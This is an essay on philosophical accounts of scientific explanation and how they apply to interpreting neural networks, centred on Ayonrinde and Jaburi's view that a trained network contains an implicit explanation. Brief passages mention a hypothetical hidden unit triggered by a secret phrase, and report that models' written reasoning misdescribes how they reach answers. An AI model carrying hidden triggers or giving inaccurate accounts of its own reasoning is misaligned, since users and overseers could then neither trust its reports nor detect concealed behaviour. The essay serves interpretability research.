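# What Counts as an Explanation of a Machine-Learning Model's Behaviour

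## What philosophers mean by an explanation

Philosophers of science use "explanation" to mean an answer to a question about why something happened or how something works. Since the 1940s they have argued over what separates an explanation from a mere description or a lucky prediction, mostly using examples from physics, medicine and biology. Neural networks, the machine-learning models behind today's image classifiers and chatbots, are a newer subject in this debate.

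Neural networks are strange because so much about them is already known. Anyone who has a network's file can read every number in it, repeat any run exactly, and change any internal quantity to any precision, whereas a biologist works with imperfect instruments on an organism that nobody can measure completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to being a physicist who could see subatomic particles unaided and move each atom at will. Yet when a network does something surprising, its makers often cannot say why. More measurements would hardly help, so something else must be missing, and what that is depends on what one takes an explanation to be.

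A network turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into another, such as a score for each possible label, in stages called layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, a common kind of unit computes max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The result is the unit's activation, which is computed afresh for every input. As Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, programmers choose the number of layers, the units in each, their connections and the learning procedure. They do not choose the weights, of which there may be billions. An automatic procedure called training sets these by comparing the network's outputs with the desired ones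 on many examples and repeatedly slightly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. A network generalises when it also does well on inputs that were not in its training data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this is what most needs explaining.

Kästner and Crook give a good example of the problem. CLIP is an image model trained to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. One might answer "why?" by printing out every multiplication in the run. One might instead highlight the label as the part of the picture that mattered, which is true but doesn't explain why the writing outweighed the apple. Or one might cite the units researchers found inside the model that respond to both images and written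 text. Most people feel that the third answer is the best, and the philosophical accounts are attempts to say why.

### Deriving the event from a law

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim opened the modern debate in 1948 by proposing that to explain an event is to deduce it from a law of nature. They called the description of the puzzling event the explanandum and the statements that account for it the explanans. Both words are now also used for the things described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists their conditions: the explanans must be true, the explanandum must follow from it logically, and at least one law must be essential to the derivation. For example, we can explain the position of Mars at a later date by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's present position and velocity. The law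 in such an argument can be "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure", but not "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", even if that is true. There is still no agreed account of what makes the difference. Hempel thought that such a derivation gives understanding because it shows that we should have expected the event in the circumstances.

The best-known difficulty involves a flagpole. If the pole has height h and the sun stands at angle θ above the horizon, the shadow has length s = h / tan θ, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. But the equation can be rearranged as h = s · tan θ, so the same laws also let us derive the pole's height from its shadow. This derivation meets every condition, yet no one believes that the shadow explains the height. Wesley Salmon added a case about relevance. All men who regularly take birth-control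 pills fail to become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so John Jones fails to become pregnant. The deduction is sound, but the pills are irrelevant to why he doesn't become pregnant.

The same objection applies to treating a network's arithmetic as an explanation of its output. The output follows with certainty from the weights and the input. Whether a set of weights counts as a law is debatable, but the derivation is otherwise about as strong as it could be. If derivation were enough for explanation, a printout of every multiplication would explain why the network mislabelled the apple.

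### Probabilities, causes and interventions

Salmon's first repair, in 1971, replaced deduction with statistical relevance. Within a class A, a property C is relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Taking the pill is therefore relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, whose probability of pregnancy is zero either way. To explain why a patient recovered quickly from a strep infection, one divides such patients into groups until no further factor changes the probability of quick recovery within any group, states the probability for each group, and says which group this patient belongs to. In Salmon's example, two groups are enough: patients who took penicillin against a non-resistant strain, and all other patients.

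Probabilities do not settle what causes what, however. Under standard assumptions, the pattern of statistical relevance is the same whether B causes both A and C or A causes B, which causes C. An explanation ought to distinguish the two arrangements. By 1984 Salmon had moved on to causal processes, which he defined by their ability to carry a mark. A moving baseball is a causal process because a scuff travels with it, but a moving shadow is not, because a dent in it vanishes unless somebody keeps making it. On this view, explaining an event means tracing the processes that led to it and the points where they met. Christopher Hitchcock objected that a process can also carry things that are irrelevant to the outcome. A cue passes both momentum and a smear of chalk to a billiard ball, and the ball carries both, but only the momentum explains what happens at the next collision. Salmon conceded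 in 1997 that processes alone do not determine what is relevant. Anyone who traces signals through a network faces the same problem on a larger scale, since a great deal of information about a photograph presumably passes through the layers without affecting the label.

James Woodward's 2003 account, now the most influential in work on neural networks, defines causation in terms of experimental interventions. An intervention sets a quantity C to a chosen value in a way that can affect an outcome E only through C. C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probability of E. An explanation needs a rule E = f(C), the actual value of C and, most importantly, correct answers about how E would have differed had C been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long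 charged wire. The field depends on the density of the charge and the distance from the wire, and Coulomb's law can also be used to work out what would happen if the wire were bent into a loop. Painting the wire another colour would not change the field, so colour is not part of the explanation. This test mostly resolves the older puzzles. Shortening the flagpole shortens its shadow, but using a lamp to shorten the shadow does not change the pole's height. Mr Jones's pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without them either.

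Woodward does not ask for laws of nature. Hooke's rule for springs, F = −kX, fails once someone stretches the spring until it breaks, but within its range it holds under intervention, and within that range it explains. That suits trained networks, which nobody expects to obey universal laws. They also allow interventions of a purity that medicine never gets: a researcher sets one activation to a chosen value, reruns the network and reads off the result. (Causal abstraction, the formal relation by which researchers compare a simple causal model with a network under matched interventions, builds on this idea.)

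Critics object, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that if an explanation improves with the number of what-if questions it answers, the most detailed description should always be the best. For a network, that would be the full list of weights, which answers every such question but which we already had at the start. Woodward replies that a few coarse quantities sometimes make the fine ones irrelevant. For many purposes, once we know a gas's temperature and pressure, the details of its molecules add almost nothing. This reply works for a network only if the network has coarse quantities of that sort, which is an empirical question.

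Some explanations may not be causal. For example, twenty-three strawberries will not divide evenly among three children, and the reason seems to be arithmetical. Woodward suggests that an explanation is non-causal when we can change the factors it cites but their link to the outcome is mathematical. A network is hard to classify by that standard, because we can change its weights and its outputs follow from them by arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still treat explanations of networks as causal, which seems more useful because researchers learn about networks mainly by intervening on them.

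### Mechanisms and their parts

Working biologists rarely cite laws. *Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005) reports a search of journal article titles that found 302 containing both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", and none containing both "law" and "protein synthesis". It concludes that biologists explain why something happens by explaining how it happens. It defines a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. For example, the heart pumps blood because its chambers contract and relax and its valves block the return flow, all in the right order. A rule that only links inputs to outputs is not a mechanism in this sense, however accurate it is.

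Kästner and Crook want researchers to study large networks as they would an organism, by breaking the behaviour into sub-tasks, finding the components that perform them, and checking this by experiment. Rabiza agrees in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, but warns against assuming that the right components are individual neurons, the obvious candidates. Studying one neuron in isolation often doesn't reveal what it contributes to the whole.

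Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, doubts that mechanists can say how to tell when one has found the right parts. The paper's example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. The textbook explanation goes from receptors and channels to a wave of sodium entering the cell, then calcium, then release. Franklin-Hall compares it with three alternatives. One includes in the chain of steps a slight vibration of the membrane, which always accompanies the first step but affects nothing later. Another divides the neuron crosswise into four equal chunks and correctly describes each chunk changing the state of the next, ending in release. The third describes every atom. All three have organised parts that change in regular ways, but none is a good explanation. Mechanists reply that an explanation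 should cite causes, divide the system into its natural parts and stay at the right level. Franklin-Hall objects that they have never spelled out these standards well enough to exclude the bad cases.

Dividing a forty-layer network into four blocks of ten layers is an exact counterpart to the quarter-neuron. Each block's output determines the next block's output. This description is true and causal, and intervention would confirm it, but it explains nothing about the apple. A successful intervention therefore shows that a part matters, but not that it is a sensible part to talk about.

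Mechanists also disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse gave membrane channels a role but did not explain how they open. Carl Craver therefore regards it as only a sketch of a mechanism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, while others hold that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

### Patterns, and the person who asks

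Philip Kitcher located the merit of an explanation in what it shares with other explanations. On this view, science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, with strict limits on what can fill each pattern. Kitcher uses this to show why a flagpole's shadow does not explain its height. We already explain the sizes of things, from mountains to organisms, by how they arose and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derived sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions, and replacing the first pattern with it would lose most of the old ones, because many objects cast no useful shadow. The standard counterexample to Kitcher's view is the solar system. Newton's laws let us calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. Both calculations use the same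 laws and the same kinds of data, so neither unifies more than the other, yet we do not think that next year's positions explain today's. Unification still seems to be a merit in an explanation, though not the only thing that matters. For example, the discovery about CLIP's units is worth more because it applies to any object with a misleading label, not only to the apple.

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980, against earlier accounts, that an explanation is an answer to a question, and that parts of the question usually go unstated. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this conductor is warped rather than another, or why it is warped now when it wasn't before. The questioner may want a cause or a function. The alternatives the questioner has in mind form the contrast class, and an answer that suits one contrast class may not suit another. Likewise, "Why did CLIP answer 'phone'?" might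 mean why it answered "phone" rather than "apple", or why it answered "phone" when other image models would not have.

Van Fraassen went further and argued that the flagpole's asymmetry also depends on context. In his example, the length of a tower's shadow explains the tower's height, because the builder chose the height to cast a shadow of that length. Critics answered that the builder's wish, not the shadow, explains the height. Kitcher and Salmon raised a more damaging objection. If context alone decides what is relevant, someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen can fairly reply that present-day science rules such relations out, but this gives no guidance when scientists agree that a model is true and dispute whether it explains anything, as is often the case with networks.

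Kästner and Crook define a system as opaque to a person when that person doesn't know the elements that matter for their purposes. A developer and a rejected loan applicant may therefore lack different knowledge about the same network.

### In the world or in the head

Salmon distinguished ontic and epistemic views of explanation. On an ontic view, an explanation is a structure in the world, so the channels and the sodium themselves explain the nerve impulse, whether or not anybody has noticed them. On an epistemic view, an explanation is something people make, such as a model, a diagram or an argument. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, though mechanists, take the epistemic view. They argue that cells had working mechanisms long before there were biologists, and those mechanisms explained nothing to anyone. People also propose wrong mechanistic explanations, and a wrong explanation can't be the mechanism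 it describes, because that mechanism does not exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "ontic" slightly differently, for explanations that refer to real entities rather than to fictions that happen to predict well. The two usages are compatible. Someone can hold that every explanation is a human product and still require that the parts it names exist. The proposal that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour is closer to Salmon's stronger sense.

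Explanation differs from prediction. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. We can also explain events that we would not have predicted. Salmon's statistical account, for example, allows us to explain a recovery that had only a one-in-five chance. Explanation also differs from understanding, which belongs to a person. The equations of general relativity explain why starlight bends near the sun, but a reader with no physics can have the correct derivation without understanding it.

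People can also talk past one another because they are describing the same machine at different levels. In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three. The computational level concerns what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a machine that adds computes sums at the first level. At the second, it may work in decimal digits and carry the one, or it may work in binary. At the third, it may consist of gears or transistors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply these levels to networks and restate the original puzzle by saying that we know essentially everything about the implementation, which is multiplication by the weights on computer chips,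 but often very little about the algorithm.

### Understanding as compression

An algorithm is usually a shorter description of a model than its weights, and some philosophers think understanding consists in this kind of shortening. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) gives the example of a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If he had forgotten one line in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers only a few principles and the general shape of the argument, and can rebuild the rest. Wilkenfeld argues that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation.

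The measure of "shorter" comes from information theory. The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million bits to write out in full, and hardly any if one writes "alternate, starting with 0, a million times". A random string allows no such saving. For real data, which mix pattern and noise, the minimum description length principle tells us to choose the hypothesis H that makes the total

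L(H) + L(D | H)

as small as possible. L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of the data D once H is available to help describe them. A crude hypothesis is short but leaves many errors to record. An overgrown one records the noise as if it were law. The best total tends to fall in between, and hypotheses chosen in this way tend to do better on new data.

Wilkenfeld admits that the account has awkward consequences. Suppose that 22 noisy measurements come from a quadratic curve, but a tenth-degree curve fits them better. If we want to understand only those 22 points, the tenth-degree curve may give more understanding than the quadratic with a list of its errors. The quadratic gives more understanding only if we care about how the points fit into the wider world. The same worry applies to an explanation of a network if researchers check the explanation only on the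 inputs they used to build it.

Not every compression is an explanation. A zip file can be much shorter than the document it encodes, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that it need not give anyone more understanding than the original. Wilkenfeld's account suggests two reasons. First, a zip program exploits repeated strings of symbols, which suits a computer, but no person can hold the result in mind and work out from it what the document says. Second, the file reproduces only the document, whereas someone who understands a proof can go on to prove new results. A short description therefore helps when people can use it and it captures a regularity that extends to new cases. Because people must be able to use the description, what counts as an explanation will always depend partly on human limits.

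### Five questions

Philosophers have not agreed on any one of these accounts, and it would be rash to judge every claim about a network by just one. Together, though, the accounts show what someone must specify when claiming to have explained a network.

1. What is explained? It may be one output, a pattern across a stated set of inputs, or the network's success on inputs it never met. The contrast matters too: "phone" rather than what?
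2. What does the explaining? Candidates include individual weights, groups of units, properties of the input and whole algorithms. Each choice invites Franklin-Hall's question about why the network should be cut up that way.
3. By what test does the explanation succeed? Matching the network's outputs is one test. Predicting the effects of interventions is a harder one, and shortness is a third that neither of the others guarantees.
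4. What would refute it? If any behaviour of the network would have fitted equally well, the explanation has ruled nothing out.
5. For whom is it meant? An engineer who wants to repair CLIP needs to know about the units that respond to both pictures and words. A guard whose airport scanner runs on a similar model may need to know only that a paper label can fool it.

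## The claim that a trained network contains its own explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a trained network already contains the explanation of its behaviour. On their view, the computation that leads from a picture of a labelled apple to the answer "phone" is itself the reason for that answer, and researchers have to extract it and put it into a form that people can follow. If this is right, an account of a network has to match the network's actual computation, and it can be wrong even when it predicts every output correctly.

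### A strange science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability, the study of how networks work, a "strange science" because it applies the methods of biology, observation and experiment, to the kind of abstract object that algebra studies mostly by proof. A network is a mathematical function, but researchers seldom try to prove theorems about it. They experiment on it because the part they want to understand came from training and, like the things biologists study, was not designed by anyone. Physicists usually begin with observations and look for equations that fit them, whereas interpretability researchers have the equations from the start and experiment to understand them.

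These experiments often lead researchers to posit things they cannot see directly. The quantities that matter in a network's computation are usually features, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses, rather than single neurons or weights. One feature may be spread across many neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists inferred from their effects. To defend the view as a whole, they borrow a well-known argument for believing in such particles.

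### Oracles and implicit explanations

On a common view of machine learning, a network extrapolates from examples, and only its inputs and outputs matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network seen this way to an oracle. People can have good reasons to trust an oracle, such as its track record, but those reasons have nothing to do with the subject of the prophecy. If an AI tells someone to buy a stock, the buyer would like to hear about the company's business, not just that earlier tips paid off, especially if the AI might have aims of its own. A zero-knowledge proof has the same drawback. This cryptographic technique convinces someone that a statement is true but reveals nothing else, including why it is true.

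A network's track record is also limited, because nobody can test it on every possible photograph. A description based only on inputs and outputs must therefore leave most cases out or group them together, and either way it is a poor guide to unfamiliar inputs. This is how CLIP could pass ordinary reliability tests and still misclassify an object because of a paper label.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose an alternative they call the Explanatory View, which treats a network's internal mechanisms as an implicit explanation of its behaviour. The view draws heavily on the work of the physicist David Deutsch. They start from compression, reasoning that the world is full of regularities that allow short descriptions, and that training data inherit them. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of these regularities, at least roughly. A network trained on randomised data can memorise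 its examples but has no regularities to generalise from. So a network that generalises has acquired some internal structure, and a good explanation should expose it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of a trained network's internal structure, for a given range of inputs, the "ur-explanation", after the German prefix for something original. It describes computations over learned representations. For example, training rewarded the image classifier InceptionV1 only for correct labels, but Chris Olah and colleagues found that it had learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies as a step towards recognising cars. In that sense the network contains knowledge of what cars are made of, although it cannot state it, and this is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean by implicit explanatory knowledge.

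Bechtel and Abrahamsen could fairly object to the word "explanation", since they would say that the network contains a mechanism, which explains nothing until somebody describes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly allow for this by calling networks "proto-explainers". They also concede that some networks have only memorised answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb, in which case the ur-explanation exists but we learn little about generalisation from it. Whether there is one definite structure to find matters more than what we call it.

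### When activations represent something

If the implicit explanation consists of computations over representations, researchers need a way to tell whether some activations represent anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Let h(x) be a pattern of activations that a network produces on input x, and let Z be a property of the input, such as containing a wheel. Then h(x) represents Z if it meets all three:

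1. Information. The activations carry information about Z. Formally, the mutual information I(h(x); Z), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, is high enough for researchers to train a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the activations and guesses whether there is a wheel.
2. Use. The network relies on that information. If researchers remove it from the activations, the network gets worse at its task, such as recognising cars.
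3. Possible misrepresentation. The activations can be wrong about Z. If researchers copy the relevant activations from a picture with a wheel into a run on a picture of a boat, the network becomes more likely to treat the boat picture as containing a wheel.

Finding information in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. A network that sorts cats from dogs may carry information about the camera's colour tint, and a probe could read the tint from the activations even if nothing later in the network depended on it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that researchers often imply that a model has a concept when they have shown only that a probe predicts a label. Harding's second and third criteria partly address this problem because they require interventions.

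*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, so that the same activations might represent wheels for one task and not for another, which makes such claims less general. It also drops the third criterion, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But misrepresentation does seem to help explain some mistakes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that has to register whether two inputs are the same, such as whether two faces show the same expression. If an internal part registers a match where there is none, it is natural to cite that error when explaining why the network gave the wrong label.

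### Two meanings of "faithful"

Researchers who call an explanation of a model faithful may mean either of two things. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires their intermediate steps to match. Suppose a machine adds the whole numbers from 1 to 4 one at a time, passing through 1, 3 and 6 on the way to 10. Someone explains it by the formula n(n + 1)/2, which multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20 and then halves it. The formula gives the right answer for every n, so it is behaviourally faithful, but it misdescribes how the machine works.

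Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the stricter notion explanatory faithfulness. It requires an explanation precise enough to run as a program. On a given input, the network produces activations xᵢ at layer i, and the explanation produces a value sᵢ for that layer. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a distribution D of inputs to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer for inputs from D. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe explanatory faithfulness as matching the ur-explanation, which is a different requirement.

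### Four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this goal to say which research counts as mechanistic interpretability. An explanation qualifies if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They do not claim that other research is worthless.

A model-level explanation covers only the network. A language model takes some text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. People use the model through a system that picks a token from those probabilities and may also run searches, call other programs or combine several models. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, a model-level explanation accounts for those two numbers. Whether the user sees "yes" also depends on how the system picks a token.

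This condition excludes explanations that rely on a model's written reasoning, the text that many language models produce before answering. Producing that text takes many runs of the network, with a token chosen after each, so it belongs to the system rather than to the network alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distrust the text because several experiments have found that models do not reliably describe the process behind their answers. They therefore call it "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the real process without driving it. That seems too strong, because each token a model writes while reasoning becomes part of its next input, so the text can affect the answer even where it misdescribes how the model reached it. A researcher might treat the text as one cause of the answer without accepting it as an explanation.

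Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the restriction to models has a drawback. People mostly deal with systems, and knowing the network thoroughly may not be enough to predict what a system does when it searches over many possible answers or contains several interacting models. They compare groups of interacting models to a flock of birds or a market, which one may not understand by studying the members one at a time. They regard the field's focus on models as an accident of history and see room for a separate field that explains systems.

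The ontic condition requires an explanation to refer to real things. One of their examples is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This gives each causal step, but it fails the condition because the aether does not exist. They also apply the condition to research on why some networks suddenly begin to generalise long after memorising their training examples. One proposed answer is that training favours more "efficient" circuits, which they class as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency. That classification is debatable, since temperature is also a summary measure, and physicists treat it as real even though no single molecule has a temperature.

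A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from beginning to end without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" fails this requirement because it refers to real atoms but leaves out the steps by which they make the cube heavy. The requirement also excludes correlations (ice cream sells well on days with shark attacks), purposes (the heart is there to pump blood) and appeals to a law alone (the rod expanded because metals expand when heated). In interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it excludes concept-based methods, which look for human concepts in a model without tracing how the model computes with them.

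The term "falsifiability" comes from Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must rule something out. Almost no experiment could refute the claim that CLIP "has learned a suitable representation of phones". A more specific claim is that certain units respond to the written word "phone", and that CLIP will call an apple labelled "phone" an apple if we silence them, which a quick experiment could refute.

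### Testing the definition

The simplest way to test the definition is to apply it to an obviously useless explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves supply the example of a computation's full trace, which is the same printout of every multiplication. For an input x with output y, the trace is a formal proof that f(x) = y, and its intermediate values are exactly the network's activations. It also meets all four conditions, since it concerns only the network, refers to quantities that exist, leaves no gaps, and would be refuted by a single wrong number. Yet it does not explain why the network mislabelled the apple. A copy of the network also meets the conditions, and it covers every input and every intervention as well, but it does not explain the mislabelling either.

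Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that such explanations are valid but say they are not good, because they are neither concise nor illuminating. They leave what makes one valid explanation better than another to later work on explanatory virtues. Still, a trace matches the activations without matching the ur-explanation, which is supposed to describe what the network has learned rather than just list numbers. The demand for a gapless chain of causes even pushes researchers towards the trace, so another requirement is needed to steer them away from it.

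Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a follow-up that Ayonrinde co-wrote, add the missing pressure by applying the minimum description length principle, with the network's behaviour B as the data and the explanation E as the hypothesis:

L(B) = L(E) + L(B | E)

Here L(B | E) is the length of the corrections needed to fix the explanation's mistakes. A full copy of the network needs no corrections but is enormous. Describing each component as "a mathematical function" is true and very short, but the corrections then have to supply all the detail. Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the shortest explanation that stays above a chosen level of faithfulness, and require it to be detailed enough to rebuild each part it explains. This rules out the trace as an explanation, but the standard still depends on people, because the explanation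 has to be in a language they understand.

An explanation can match every activation in the data and still be wrong. Suppose a ReLU unit computes max(0, 2x + 1), and x is positive for every input in D. The explanation y = 2x + 1 gives the correct value for all of these inputs, but at x = −3 it gives −5, while the unit outputs 0. The explanation omits the cut-off at zero, which is part of the mechanism but doesn't affect the unit's output for any input in D.

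The omission can be serious. Suppose a unit computes max(0, z − 10), and z never exceeds 4 on the ordinary inputs in D. The unit then outputs 0 throughout D, so an explanation that ignores it fits perfectly there. But if z jumps to 12 when a user types a secret phrase, that unit may be the one a safety engineer most needs to know about.

A researcher can test the accounts by setting x to −3 directly and seeing which one predicts the result. Gauderis and colleagues point out that one can measure the mismatch on naturally occurring data or under interventions, but that only interventions ensure that the explanation is causally faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to want causal faithfulness too. In their closing discussion, they ask that the explanation's causal structure match the network's at each stage, but their formal definition compares only values on D. A definition that included interventions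 would have to specify which ones count, since some will put the network into states that no real input could produce, and its behaviour there may not matter.

The words "at each layer" also raise a problem. As Gauderis and colleagues observe, a designer can often spread the same computation over more layers or fit it into fewer, and researchers have found circuits that run across several layers. The best available explanation might describe what a network does over three layers in a single step, and it would then have no separate value to compare with each layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists how to divide a network into parts as one of the field's open problems.

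The definition also does not specify how close a match must be. If CLIP scores "phone" at 5.01 and "apple" at 5.00, an error of 0.02 can change the label, while in other cases an error of 1 may change nothing. The researcher Dmitry Vaintrob has remarked that one can interpret a network only at some scale of precision, and the researcher Nora Belrose added that one must also choose how to measure precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with both and conclude that the best explanation depends partly on what its user wants to do.

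Finally, an explanation may refer to a wheel where the network has several hundred numbers. To compare the two, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the explanation's variables. The definition places no limits on this map, and a sufficiently flexible one could itself perform much of the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

### The argument from miracles

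Even a perfect definition of faithfulness would not show that a network contains an implicit explanation to be faithful to. To argue that it does, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn to what they call the strongest argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true and the unseen things they mention exist. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if realism were false. For example, satellite navigation depends on corrections from relativity theory, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence that the corrections work if relativity were nowhere near the truth.

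Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice, first with the network in place of the scientific theory. Networks play Go, classify images and write code very successfully, including in cases that were not in their training data. If their internal representations bore no relation to things in the world, that success would be miraculous. So well-trained networks probably represent real things, and their computations probably approximate real regularities. If so, biologists could learn about proteins by studying a network that predicts protein structure.

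The second time, a researcher's explanation of the network takes that place. Suppose it correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations in Harding's sense. It would be a remarkable coincidence if such an explanation bore no resemblance to the network's real computation, so it probably approximates the ur-explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that statistical tests of proposed circuits can supply this kind of evidence, though they add that the tests researchers run may be much too weak. They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique.

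The first of these two steps concerns how well a network fits the world, and the second concerns how well an explanation fits the network. The steps are more independent than they look, because a researcher can correctly describe how a network computes its answers even when the network represents the world badly. Explaining networks therefore depends mainly on the second step.

### Base rates, shortcuts and rivals

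The first objection is statistical. Let T be the claim that a network's features correspond to real things, and S the fact that it predicts well. Putnam's argument assumes that P(S | T) is high and P(S | not T) is low, say 0.9 and 0.1. But the probability we want also depends on how common such networks were to begin with:

P(T | S) = P(S | T)P(T) / [P(S | T)P(T) + P(S | not T)P(not T)]

If only 5% of networks have features that correspond to real things, the probability that a successful network has such features is 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32. Most successful networks would then lack them, and assuming a higher starting figure would assume what the argument is meant to show.

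Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids this mistake by using the observable rate of success across a field. If half of all networks succeed, then 0.5 = 0.9 × P(T) + 0.1 × (1 − P(T)), which makes P(T) 0.5 and P(T | S) 0.9. But this version still assumes that networks without the right features rarely succeed. If that chance is 0.45 instead of 0.1 and everything else stays the same, P(T | S) falls from 0.9 to 0.2. It is also unclear which networks to count, since developers discard their failures. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, finds that the argument's force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are, which is not encouraging for a young field whose researchers are still deciding whether to work with neurons, circuits or something else.

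Success without the right features may not be rare, because a network can do very well by relying on a shortcut, something that merely tends to accompany what we care about. CLIP matched pictures with text successfully while giving written words more weight than the objects they were stuck to. Written words are also part of the world, so CLIP did represent something real, but defending the claim this way weakens its conclusion. Success then shows only that a network has learned some regularity, which may not be the one we would have named. Success on new test images from the same source as the training images is especially weak evidence that a network has learned the right features, because the shortcut usually works on those images too.

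Selection during training explains how we came to have a successful network, but not what makes this particular network succeed. Similarly, a driving test explains why licence holders as a group can drive, but not what any of them does at a roundabout. This distinction answers a possible objection that no miracle needs explaining, because training selects networks that succeed. Van Fraassen said something similar about scientific theories, that we see only the ones that survived.

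Some philosophers argue for a weaker conclusion. An earlier argument held that successful AI systems contain accurate representations. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) replaces it with an argument that they contain "quasi-representations", internal states that would count as representations if they were also about something. Its example is the weather-forecasting system GraphCast. This weaker conclusion is easier to accept because it is compatible with anti-realism, but it gives less support to the claim that features stand for things in the world.

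The claim of uniqueness faces the hardest objection. An explanation's success may show that it is roughly right, but it does not rule out other explanations that would succeed equally well. Suppose that two neurons, a and b, each carry a copy of the same positive signal, and the output is the larger of the two. "The signal reaches the output through a" fits every input, and so does "the signal reaches the output through b". These explanations are mirror images and equally short, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two minimal explanations related in this way, and researchers experimenting on small networks have found many rival explanations that fit.

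A defender of uniqueness can reply that interventions distinguish between the accounts of a and b. Setting a to zero leaves the output unchanged, which refutes the first account, and setting b to zero refutes the second. Only the longer account, that the output is the larger of the two, is consistent with both results. Stricter tests can therefore sometimes restore a single answer, though the explanation becomes more complicated. The argument from miracles does not settle whether they always can. A defender can also say that there is one ur-explanation and many ways of presenting it to people with different needs. That is consistent, but it makes the ur-explanation harder to distinguish from the complete description of the network, which is certainly unique but which we already had.

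### A case for mechanisms without a hidden explanation

Kästner and Crook arrive at much the same research programme without any of this. They start from what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy, in which developers use separate tools to answer separate questions. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple model around a single decision to show which parts of the input mattered. Others identify the changes that would have got a rejected loan applicant approved. Kästner and Crook think these tools serve their separate purposes, but that no collection of them shows how the system works as a whole, which one needs to know to anticipate its behaviour in new situations. They note that under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to understand the systems' capacities and limitations.

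Their main evidence is the work of Olah's team on how InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers generated images that strongly excited each neuron, sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to, and traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors to the input. They found a circuit of about 50,000 weights over five layers, in which simple edge filters feed into detectors for short lines, and detectors for lines and rough curves feed into the curve detectors. To check that the neurons weren't responding to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of the researchers also set the weights of a new circuit by hand according to this account, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did.

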